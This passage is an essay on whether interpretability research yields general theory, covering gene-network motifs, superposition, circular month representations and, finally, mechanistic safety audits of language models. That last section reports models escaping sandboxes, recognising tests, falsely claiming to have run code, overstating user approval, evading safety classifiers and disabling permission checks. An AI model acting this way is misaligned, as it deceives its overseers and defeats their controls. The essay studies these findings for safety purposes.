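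Ahnert and Fink (2016) reply in *Form and function in gene regulatory networks* that wiring determines something more abstract than a particular pattern of activity. They studied all 104 distinct three-gene motifs, treating each gene as either on or off, so each motif has eight possible states. From any state, the motif eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle. One of their measures, basin entropy, describes how the starting states divide among these outcomes. It is 0 if all eight lead to the same outcome and 1 bit if they split evenly between two.

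Wiring constrains this measure and the variety of cycle lengths that a motif can produce. That is useful for a general classification, but to determine whether a particular loop delays switching on or switching off, a biologist also needs to know how Z combines its inputs.

### One computation, many mechanisms

Neuroscientists have also tried classifying circuits by what they compute. In 2012 Matteo Carandini and David Heeger proposed that the brain uses "canonical neural computations", standard operations that it repeats in different places for different purposes. Their main example was divisive normalization, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input relative to the activity around it.

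Let D be a unit's drive, the strength of the input that it prefers. In a simple version, its response is

response = D² / (c + sum of all squared drives),

where c is a constant and the sum includes the unit itself. With c = 1, a drive of 3 gives the following responses, compared with a drive ten times as strong:

| Unit's drive | Neighbour's drive | Unit's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
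| 3 | 4 | 9/26 = 0.35 |
| 30 | 40 | 900/2,501 = 0.36 |

The neighbour lowers the response a lot, but making both drives ten times stronger hardly changes it. Normalization therefore preserves information about relative strength without requiring neurons to fire impossibly fast. It describes how neurons in the visual cortex respond to overlapping patterns, and researchers have applied similar equations to smell in fruit flies. Different cells and synapses can carry out normalization.

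In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2013) argues that models of computations such as normalization explain by showing what role the computation plays in processing information. The philosopher David Kaplan had required that the variables in an explanatory model correspond to parts of a mechanism, and that the relations between variables correspond to causal relations between those parts. Chirimuuta objects that normalization recurs across systems with different biophysical details, so the details of any one system do little to explain why it recurs. In Chirimuuta's view, a better explanation is that normalization helps neurons code information efficiently, for example by making their responses less redundant. Chirimuuta compares this with explanations in evolutionary biology that show why a trait is close to optimal.

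*Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* rejects the conclusion that mechanisms have limited explanatory value here. A mechanist can accept that several circuits normalize and still want to know how each one does it. If one circuit normalizes through inhibitory synapses and another through a different mechanism, a drug that blocks inhibition should disrupt only the first. The normalization equation alone doesn't predict this difference. Brun and colleagues, in *How do Computational Models in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences Explain?*, take the intermediate position that many, but not all, accounts of computational explanation meet the same criteria as causal explanation.

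The addition networks are evidence that both sides are partly right. Clock and Pizza networks do the same job with different circuits, and both benefit from combining several frequencies. But a Pizza network is particularly weak when the two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, and predicting that weakness requires knowing the mechanism. A theory that groups circuits by role could cover more networks but miss some of their weaknesses.

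Normalization is not good evidence of convergence in transformers, though. At each layer, a transformer usually rescales a token's activations by a measure of their overall size, and an attention head divides each token's score by a sum over all the available tokens. Engineers put both steps into the architecture, so we can't learn what training tends to produce by finding them in two models.

### Motifs in trained networks

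Olah and colleagues described recurring patterns in InceptionV1 as motifs, an idea they took from biology. In the motif "union over cases", the network detects versions of something separately and then combines them, as it does with dog heads facing left and right. In equivariance, a family of units detects the same thing at different orientations, and their connections rotate to match. Researchers can therefore measure the connections into one curve detector and predict those into the others. Olah and colleagues also counted superposition as a motif, and thought that studying motifs might eventually matter more than studying individual circuits.

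They identified these patterns by inspection and did not compare their frequency with a baseline. Such comparisons seem to be rare or absent for trained networks, including in work from 2025 and 2026. This gap matters because some patterns are almost certain to appear anyway.

Consider the feed-forward loop in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every head can influence the heads in all later layers through the residual stream, so any three heads from different layers form a feed-forward loop. There are

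220 × 12³ = 380,160

such loops before training starts, since there are 220 ways to choose three layers. Closed circles are impossible because information moves only towards later layers as the model processes a token. A researcher could keep only the strong connections, but randomizing them without respecting the order of the layers would create circles that no transformer can contain. Feed-forward loops would then probably look unusually common for reasons that have nothing to do with training.

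A fairer baseline would shuffle connections so that each one still joins the same two layers. Comparing the network with an untrained copy, or with one trained on random labels, would also help separate the effects of architecture, training and task.

The signs of the connections also matter for union over cases. The simplest version has two units in one layer, two in the next and one that combines them, with six connections in all. Each early unit excites a different later unit and inhibits the other, and both later units excite the last. If signs were random and equally likely, two of the 64 possible combinations would fit, because either early unit could excite either later unit. About 3 per cent of such groups would therefore show the pattern by chance, which could be many groups in a big network.

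Even a count that differs clearly from its baseline may not identify a cause. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) examined a network with two types of node and found about six standard deviations fewer open paths than in randomized versions of the network. One component seemed to account for 63 per cent of the shortfall. But when the analysis was repeated with some of the data deleted or a threshold changed, that share ranged from 37 to 117 per cent, with a median of 65 per cent. The paper therefore reports the shortfall but does not attribute it to that component.

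### Parts that serve several tasks

Reused components are perhaps a more promising basis for a theory of language models than small wiring patterns. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) compared the circuits that a larger version of GPT-2 uses for two tasks. One is the familiar task of completing sentences about two people. The other is naming the colour of one of several coloured objects described in the prompt. The tasks have little language in common, but both require the model to choose an item from earlier in the text and copy it. About 78 per cent of the attention heads in the two circuits were the same.

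Merullo and colleagues then used what they knew about the name task to improve performance on the colour task. In the sentences about people, some heads direct attention away from the wrong name, but these heads did not do the equivalent job for colours. When the researchers adjusted four heads in the middle layers to behave as they did with names, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. This is much stronger evidence of a shared process than the overlap alone.

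The overlap also needs a baseline. If each circuit contained 30 of the model's 384 heads, two random selections of that size would share about two heads on average (30 × 30/384), or roughly 8 per cent of each circuit. But some heads probably matter on almost any text, so circuits for unrelated tasks may also overlap more than this. Comparing these two circuits with circuits for several unrelated tasks would better test whether they have something special in common.

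All of this concerns reuse within one model. Recurring types of attention head, such as induction heads and name movers, offer a way to extend it to other models, because researchers define them by behaviour rather than position. But like the bi-fan, the same type of head can have different effects in different surroundings. For example, copy suppression heads helped Pythia models with the sentences about people but worked against the right answer in GPT-2 small.

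### What such a theory would have to specify

A middle-range theory of circuits would need four things. It should identify the family of networks that it covers, the conditions under which the circuit forms, the circuit's function, and the cases where the circuit fails to form or does something else. Without the last of these, its proponents could explain away any missing circuit as an exception. The feed-forward loop and induction heads already have most of what is needed:

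| | Feed-forward loop that needs both inputs | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Gene regulation networks | Transformer language models with at least two attention layers |
| Conditions | Brief false signals that are costly to act on | Enough reliable repetition in the training text |
| Function | Delays a response until the signal has lasted | Continue sequences that appeared earlier |
| Failure cases | Internal noise alone favours the diamond instead | Very short contexts prevent them; large models rely on other heads for few-shot tasks |

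The entries for induction heads come partly from experiments that changed the training conditions, and a formula predicts roughly when the heads will form. This makes them a better example of a middle-range theory than most named circuits, although the threshold for how much repetition they need still doesn't fit natural text. There is better evidence about why the feed-forward loop might be useful, but the conditions under which it forms come from simulated evolution, which biologists can't easily repeat in bacteria over the same span of time.

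Researchers have described what the union over cases motif does and found some examples, but they largely don't know when it forms and when it fails to. They could find out by retraining networks on different images. If the motif forms because the training images show the same object in visibly different poses, a network trained only on left-facing dogs should form a single pathway for dog heads and no unit that combines two. Researchers could then gradually add right-facing dogs and find out how many it takes for the second pathway to appear.

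## Which general principles has interpretability produced, and are they theory?

Retraining a vision model on left-facing dogs would test a theory of a single motif. Interpretability researchers also rely on a few claims they expect to hold for nearly every trained network. These include the four working assumptions that Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to make precise: linear representability, locality, sparsity and compositionality.

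These four claims would be the closest thing the field has to general laws if they were true and someone could explain why. But a claim can hold for every network just because of how researchers define its terms or build their tools. Part of each claim is guaranteed in this way, and the rest could turn out to be false.

| Assumption | What cannot fail | What could be false | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
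| Linear representability | True by definition if "feature" means a direction | Each property the network uses lies along one direction | Observed regularity for many properties, false for some |
| Locality | Every computation happens in some components | A few components carry out each computation | Working assumption, true of some mechanisms |
| Sparsity | Sparse autoencoders produce sparse features by design | The network's own features are rarely active | Observed regularity in data, working assumption about networks |
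| Compositionality | Layers feed into one another by design | The steps are simple and separable | Working assumption with good small examples |

None of them is a derived result for language models, although researchers have derived versions of the first for simpler ones.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong form of linear representability, in which directions best describe every concept, from a weak form, in which they describe some concepts well. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form. Simple linear probes can read many properties off a model's activations, and adding the right direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour as expected. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also gives a reason to expect linear representations. Most of a network's arithmetic is multiplication and addition, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out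 a direction in one step. This makes directions a convenient format, but it doesn't rule out formats that take more steps to read.

Locality is hard to test. When researchers remove attention heads, later components partly compensate, and Hu and colleagues note that the amount of compensation varies between inputs, so a small effect doesn't show that a head was unused. A large effect can also be misleading. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its singing, but permanent damage to the same region impairs it only for a while. The sudden silencing apparently disrupts other circuits that can eventually work without the region.

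For sparsity, the evidence is partly built into the main tool. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to minimize

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where h is the model's activations, z is the list of feature strengths, D turns that list back into activations and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. The penalty pushes z towards sparsity whatever h is like. A more informative result is how accurately a short list of features can rebuild the activations. There is better evidence that the properties themselves are rare. As Elhage and colleagues point out, most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

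### How five features fit in two dimensions

The principle researchers have worked out most fully is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. It is not on Simon and colleagues' list, but it combines linear directions with sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network small enough to analyse. The input x is a list of n numbers, each standing for a feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

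h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature, b is the bias (a list of adjustable constants), and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, giving more weight to more important features.

Without the ReLU, the best network with m dimensions represents the m most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. Adding the ReLU makes the result depend on how rare the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented only the two most important ones. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as a pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart.

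If the directions in the pentagon have length 1, the overlap is cos 72° = 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 between features that are not neighbours. The outputs below are for a network with no bias and active features at a value of 1.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
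| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

With one active feature, the ReLU removes the two overlaps of −0.81 completely and leaves two false signals of 0.31. A negative bias can shrink those signals, and the network lengthens its directions to keep the active feature's output near 1. For example, a bias of −0.45 and a squared length of 1.45 would give outputs of almost exactly 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. But the same bias would make the outputs for weaker inputs too low (an input of 0.5 would come out as about 0.28), so trained networks end up with only a slight negative bias.

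The network does much worse on the last row of the table. Features 1 and 3 are active, but the output for feature 2, which is absent, is higher than for either of them. Superposition therefore works well only if features are seldom active together. If each of the five features is active half the time, 84 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, compared with 20 per cent if each is active a tenth of the time.

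### When sharing a dimension pays

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one dimension, can be calculated by hand. Let p be the probability that a feature is active. The network can give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other. Its expected squared error is then the variance of the ignored feature, p/3 − p²/4. Or it can put the two features in opposite directions, so that it makes mistakes only when both are active. With no bias, its expected squared error is p²/3.

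Sharing is better than ignoring a feature whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, sharing gives an error of 0.003 and ignoring gives 0.031. When Elhage and colleagues varied both rarity and importance, their trained networks switched abruptly between strategies, broadly matching their calculations. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing.

Their toy model also has more specific consequences. They define the share of a dimension that feature i gets as

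Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, one of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a corner of the pentagon scores 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), which is 2/5. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at such fractions instead of spreading evenly. The clusters corresponded to pairs, triangles, pentagons and a few solid shapes.

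Correlations between features also affect how a network arranges them. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles if there is room, while features that never occur together end up in opposite directions. If the data influence which unrelated features share a neuron, two networks trained separately on the same data may put some of the same features together. A researcher could check this without understanding either network in full.

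Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from these findings, and suspected that the tidy geometry was at least partly peculiar to their model. Even in that model, a pentagon of five features collapses into two opposite pairs when one feature is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, and features of language differ in frequency by far more than that.

### Does superposition happen in language models?

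Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. The usual evidence for it is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Sparse autoencoders can also find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so finding such features does not show that superposition occurs.

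Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, so researchers can't reliably run the obvious test, which is to count a model's features. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to, but admitted that this was slightly circular. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition among their open problems.

Language models follow scaling laws, in which the loss falls as a power of the model's size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked what superposition would imply for the exponent. They trained versions of Elhage and colleagues' toy network with features of unequal frequency, and used weight decay to control how much superposition occurred.

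With weak superposition, a network of width m represents roughly the m most frequent features and ignores the rest, so the loss is the total frequency of the ignored features. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), so the exponent depends entirely on the data.

With strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from overlaps. In any set of n directions in m dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by

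√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

or more, which is about √(1/m) when n is much larger than m. Squared errors therefore scale as 1/m, and doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy networks, this held for a wide range of frequency distributions, provided that they were not too skewed.

Liu and colleagues compared this with four families of language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They separated the part of the loss that depends on model size from the part that doesn't, and fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for DeepMind's Chinchilla models. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes 47 per cent of the size-dependent loss, compared with 50 per cent for an exponent of 1.

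The prediction could easily have failed, because token frequencies in text have an α close to 1, so weak superposition would suggest an exponent near zero. The result also covers far more models than any circuit does. But to make the comparison, Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features, although the interesting features are presumably more abstract. They also had to assume that the loss from limited depth falls in a similar way, because wider models in these families are usually deeper too.

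They also found that the squared overlaps between tokens' output directions shrink roughly as 1/m. This is weaker support, because random directions in m dimensions have a mean squared overlap of exactly 1/m. The measurement rules out heavy clustering of tokens, but it can't distinguish a carefully packed set of directions from a random one.

The theory behind the exponent is incomplete too. Liu and colleagues did not solve their toy model mathematically, and they don't know why language models have strong superposition. In the toy networks, strong superposition required weak weight decay or even negative weight decay, which pushes the weights to grow. A year later, Simon and colleagues judged that no framework could yet reliably predict scaling exponents in realistic settings.

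### Months in a circle

The strong form of linear representability has clear counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues found that a model represents a running count along a curve, which it uses to determine when to start a new line of text.

A circle needs two dimensions. One could keep the assumption by treating the cosine and sine as separate linear features, but neither means much alone. For example, if January is at 0 degrees, April and October have the same cosine.

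Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived these shapes from the statistics of text. They worked with word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from how often words occur near one another. The argument has four steps:

1. For words i and j, compare how often they occur together, Pᵢⱼ, with how often they would do so by chance, PᵢPⱼ. The measure is M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]. It is zero for unrelated words.
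2. Assume that M depends only on the gap between two months, so that January and March have the same value as June and August. Each row of the 12 × 12 table is then the previous row moved along by one place.
3. The eigenvectors of such a table are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in a year.
4. The embeddings' main directions of variation are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as earlier work by Karkada and others had shown.

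Each month's coordinates are therefore the cosine and sine of its angle in the year, then the cosine and sine of twice that angle, and so on. In Wikipedia, the tendency of months to occur together falls off roughly exponentially with the gap. If σ is the length of that decline in half-years (a larger σ means a slower decline), the nth wave has a size proportional to

√[2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)].

For σ = 1, the second wave is about 52 per cent as large as the first and the third about 35 per cent. The first pair of waves makes the circle, and the smaller ones add ripples. For historical years, which don't repeat, the same approach gives an open curve.

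This derivation also implies that a linear probe can succeed on a curved representation, so its success doesn't establish that a feature is linear. For example, researchers can decode the year of an event from a model's activations with a linear probe, even if the model doesn't store dates along a straight line, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a line. Karkada and colleagues proved that, for equally spaced points, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/r when it can use r components.

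The predicted shapes closely matched Wikipedia word embeddings and the internal representations of language models. The match was rougher for a map of the 48 contiguous American states, partly because states are not evenly spaced.

The simple argument doesn't predict the result of one experiment. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about how often months occur with one another, and the embeddings still formed a circle with the months in order. (They left out "May", which is also an ordinary verb.) Their explanation is that so many other words are seasonal that the 144 deleted entries hardly matter. "Ski", for example, occurs with December more than with August. When they replaced the seasonal words with number words, the circle did not form.

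The proofs cover word embeddings, not transformers. A language model's representation of "May" depends on the sentence, and Karkada and colleagues found that the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month. Their theory doesn't explain this change. The researchers still expect their results to carry over to language models, partly because these models seem to learn which words occur together before they learn subtler patterns.

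Straight directions have a similar derivation. Korchinski and colleagues showed in 2025 that when words differ in a few nearly independent yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, their embeddings form parallelograms. This is why subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". On this account, yes-or-no attributes produce straight directions, while continuous ones produce curves. Hierarchies, such as animal, dog and poodle, also have a characteristic geometry, but nobody has derived it.

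### No single list of features

If features were the natural units of a network, different searches should find the same ones, but Leask and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders don't. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when it is retrained with a different random seed. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot.

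Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces that features occupy are reproducible even when the features change. The circle of months suggests how this could happen. One autoencoder might divide the circle into four seasons and another into twelve months. Their lists of features would look quite different, but both would describe the same plane.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that training will recover a model's true features. Suppose the model's activations are sparse combinations of some true list of directions. Training can recover that list if the directions are close enough to right angles to one another. If they overlap too much, several sparse combinations produce the same activations, and the activations alone can't show which combination is correct. Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models because many of their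 features are related.

The penalty on active features causes some errors. An autoencoder may have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Because the penalty is larger when both are active, the first may not activate on "short". A researcher who assumed the first feature was the model's own detector for words that start with S would wrongly conclude that the model had failed to detect the S in "short".

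Miller and colleagues (2026) trained a language model together with its autoencoder and forced the autoencoder's directions to be at right angles to one another, which makes the features much easier to recover uniquely. This could help researchers build models that are easier to inspect, but it is less informative about existing models because the training changes the model that the features describe.

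This ambiguity need not undermine a general theory that makes claims about subspaces and shapes, but it is a much more serious problem for claims about how many features a model has or which features two models share.

### A global workspace?

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues made the broader claim that language models have a global workspace. The term comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In his theory of consciousness, many specialized processes run side by side and compete for a small shared space, and whatever gets in becomes available to all the processes.

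Every transformer makes information widely available by design, because all its layers read from and add to the residual stream, so wide availability is weak evidence for a workspace. The testable parts of the claim are that the workspace has limited capacity and that information competes to enter it. If a model has a workspace in Baars's sense, most of its components should be unable to reach some of the information it uses for particular purposes. To count as a general principle, the claim would also have to hold in models from different developers.

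### Theory of a kind

The four working assumptions do worst on the tests of a theory. The only versions that apply without exception are ones that no evidence could disprove, and for the other versions nobody can say in advance which networks or properties will be exceptions. The assumptions also predict little. Knowing that a model's mechanisms are local, for example, doesn't tell a researcher where to look for them. The assumptions are more like rules of method, which researchers can reasonably keep as long as they lead to explanations that hold up under ablation.

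Superposition does better. In the toy model, it can be derived in the smallest cases, and it predicts abrupt changes that then appear in trained networks. In language models, its best result is the exponent close to 1, which applies widely but depends on several approximations.

Karkada and colleagues come closest to meeting the tests. Using their derivation, someone could count words in a corpus, predict the shape in which a model will represent the hours of the day or people's ages, and check the prediction in a model that nobody has examined. The derivation also unifies findings that looked unrelated. The waves in the modular addition network and the circle of months both follow from a table in which each row is a shifted copy of the last, as Wang and colleagues showed for addition. This symmetry comes from a rule of arithmetic in the addition network and from how people write about the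 calendar in the case of months.

But this theory describes what networks represent and doesn't explain how they use those representations. Clock and Pizza networks, for example, place numbers on the same circles but add them differently. Months may be a similar case. To find the month five months after November, a model could rotate by an angle on its circle of months, as the modular addition network does with numbers. According to Feucht and colleagues (2026), however, Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by adding in base 10.

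## Can auditing each model replace general theory in AI safety?

A developer deciding whether to release a language model needs to know whether that model is safe to use, not how language models in general represent the months. If researchers could determine this through a mechanistic audit, which is an inspection of the model's internals, the lack of a general theory would be a problem for science but not for safety.

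The case for auditing each model instead of relying on general theory is strongest when an audit finds a problem. A crack in an aircraft's wing is reason to ground that aircraft, whatever engineers know about other wings. A developer who found a harmful mechanism in a model could likewise hold the model back without knowing why training had produced the mechanism. The developer also has access to every weight and can repeat any experiment, which is more than most inspectors can do.

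Internal evidence is also becoming more valuable because models increasingly recognize tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic gave its new model more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), most of which it could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tasks, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But its outputs also included suspicions of being tested more often than those of earlier Claude models did. The newer model may be more restrained, or it may just behave better when a task looks like a test. Examining its internals might distinguish these possibilities, which more tests of the same kind can't easily do.

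The problem extends beyond one company. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

### An audit of Claude Mythos 5.1

Developers publish system cards, long documents that report a model's tests and the reasoning behind its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an audit with four steps:

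1. Automated monitoring of the model's behaviour flagged some transcripts as concerning.
2. An investigator, itself a Claude model, reviewed them with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). This tool takes the activations at one token and produces a description of them in English.
3. The investigator looked for places where the descriptions differed from what the model had written, or went beyond what its behaviour showed.
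4. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them.

In one transcript, the model, which had no tools for running code, wrote two versions of the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. The NLA's descriptions at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". In another transcript, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, for example by declining to make major decisions for the user. Nobody had mentioned grading, but at several points the NLA described the conversation as a graded exercise.

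The card lists ten patterns. In some, the model left out a caveat that its internal states marked as important, or took an action the user hadn't requested while representing the user as having approved it. In another, it reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although the readout suggested it had already decided. Anthropic concluded that the patterns were consistent with those in earlier models and that none raised a significant concern about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

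In the game example, the transcript proves that the claim was false. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented it as false, which matters because developers would correct an honest mistake differently from a fabrication. But the NLA's description alone doesn't show that this representation affected what the model wrote. Joshi and colleagues classify automatic descriptions of features as evidence of association, and note that they can score well even on random structure. NLAs describe whole activations instead of single features, but the same caution seems reasonable.

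### What Anthropic has concluded from internal evidence

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic said it was using tools from mechanistic interpretability in such an evaluation for the first time. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and repeated several evaluations, including behavioural audits and tests of deception.

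The model then cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator, while other results changed little. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two possible explanations from the card. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than in tests, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognizes misuse, in which case it would also do this in real conversations. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right. The experiment is still better evidence than a readout because it shows that changing the representation changed the behaviour.

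In June 2026, Anthropic used interpretability to argue that Mythos 5 was aware its occasional reckless actions were transgressive while it was carrying them out. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to measure how often awareness of being tested affected the model's behaviour. A judge scored transcripts of behavioural audits from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the internal readouts connected this awareness to a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts reached that level, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

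cheema objects that the card says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. That is a serious omission. The figure would be fairly harmless if awareness mainly changed the wording of answers, and alarming if it was what stopped the model from doing harm. The experiment on Opus 4.6 at least tried to measure such an effect.

So far, interpretability has helped to explain worrying behaviour, but these cards contain no case in which it alone changed a decision to release. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had learned of this by reading transcripts.

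### What a clean result shows

Finding a harmful mechanism is very different from showing that a model has none. In July 2026 Anthropic described three of those break-ins, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan relied on an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts from evaluations with internet access. Anthropic noticed the missed transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident in them. A harmful mechanism is also much harder to recognize than a break-in, because it might have no distinctive features.

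Rare behaviour is easy to miss even with a perfect detector. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, but in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. A random sample of 500 completions would have at most about a 5 per cent chance of including an example, since 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Mechanistic audits could in principle avoid this problem, because a mechanism is present in the weights even when nothing triggers it. But an NLA describes activations, which exist only while the model is processing an input. If the auditor never supplies the input that triggers the mechanism, the activations may contain nothing unusual. An audit that relies on an NLA therefore has the same limitation as ordinary testing, although it can reveal more about each input.

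We can calculate how far a clean result should reassure a developer. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a dangerous fault, and s the probability that the audit would find it. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

| Probability before the audit | Chance of finding a fault | Probability after a clean result |
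|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.7% |

A weak audit of a model that was probably safe leaves less risk than a fairly good audit of a suspicious one. A developer has to estimate both p and s from evidence outside the audit. Estimating p requires experience with similar models or an argument about what training tends to produce, while estimating s requires knowing how often the same method has found faults in models known to have them.

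Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has this structure. It gives four reasons for thinking that its models are very unlikely to have unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive:

- Earlier Anthropic models have given no sign of it.
- Training processes that researchers deliberately designed to be adversarial suggest it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes that produced these models probably didn't cause it.
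- The alignment assessment, which includes the audit, makes it unlikely.

Only the last of these involves inspecting the finished model. The third is an informal version of what the test of derivation requires. Anthropic rates it only "somewhat unlikely" that training produced such misalignment, and a better theory of training could strengthen or overturn this estimate.

### What the tools take for granted

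An auditor's tools also depend on general claims about networks. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, for example, rely on the assumption that features are directions. An NLA doesn't need this assumption, but its users assume that its descriptions stay accurate for states unlike those it was trained on.

Auditors can check some of this on the model they are auditing. For example, they could give it tasks with and without tools and see whether the NLA correctly describes which results came from actually running a tool. This would calibrate the NLA without any theory, much as people used thermometers before they understood heat.

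Calibration is much harder for the states auditors worry about most, because auditors have no confirmed examples of those states in the model. Joshi and colleagues make a related point with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, auditors who don't know which intervention would expose a fault can collect a lot of evidence that would look the same whether the model was safe or dangerous.

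One remedy is to deliberately train a fault into a model and see whether auditors find it. An earlier Anthropic risk report cites exercises with such "model organisms" as one reason to trust its alignment assessment. These exercises give a value for s, but only for planted faults. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find if training has spread them over more components, or easier if they affect behaviour more widely. To apply the figure to a new model, a developer has to argue that planted and accidental faults are alike in the ways that affect whether the tool can detect them.

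This objection is right that audits depend on general knowledge, but it doesn't show that they need a complete theory. A good record of which tools find which faults in which models would be enough for many purposes.

### A new model every few weeks

All the activations in the audit of Mythos 5.1 came from an early snapshot, and training continued afterwards. The snapshot is closely related to Mythos 5.1 itself, so most of what the investigator found probably still held. But Pythia's attention heads sometimes changed function during training, and nobody can say in advance how much more training it would take to make an audit out of date.

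New models also appear quickly. Anthropic published at least four system cards between late July and mid-November 2026. The company handles this pace partly by comparing each model with its predecessors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model isn't more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed, and has no new concerning alignment properties. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 refers to the August risk report for its overall rating.

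This saves work and is reasonable when the models are similar, but small changes can accumulate. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic accepted that greater capabilities had weakened some claims in its safety case, but kept the conclusions because it thought other evidence was sufficient. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi likes this way of presenting the argument but worries that a safety case could stay in use after it has stopped being credible. For example, if each release weakened the support by 5 per cent, no single step would look serious, but only about 60 per cent would be left after ten releases.

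Auditors can reduce the work of re-inspection by comparing a model's internals with its predecessor's and concentrating on the differences. The Opus 4.6 card has a section on such comparisons. The method works best when one model descends from the other. Corresponding parts are harder to identify in separately trained models, since heads in the middle layers can differ even when only the random seed has changed.

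A more serious difficulty is that a new model may acquire an ability its predecessor lacked. Anthropic's risk report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations. The formula for when induction heads emerge suggests how a partial theory could help. If researchers could forecast roughly when a dangerous mechanism would form, they would know which checkpoints to audit closely, even if they didn't know exactly what they would find.

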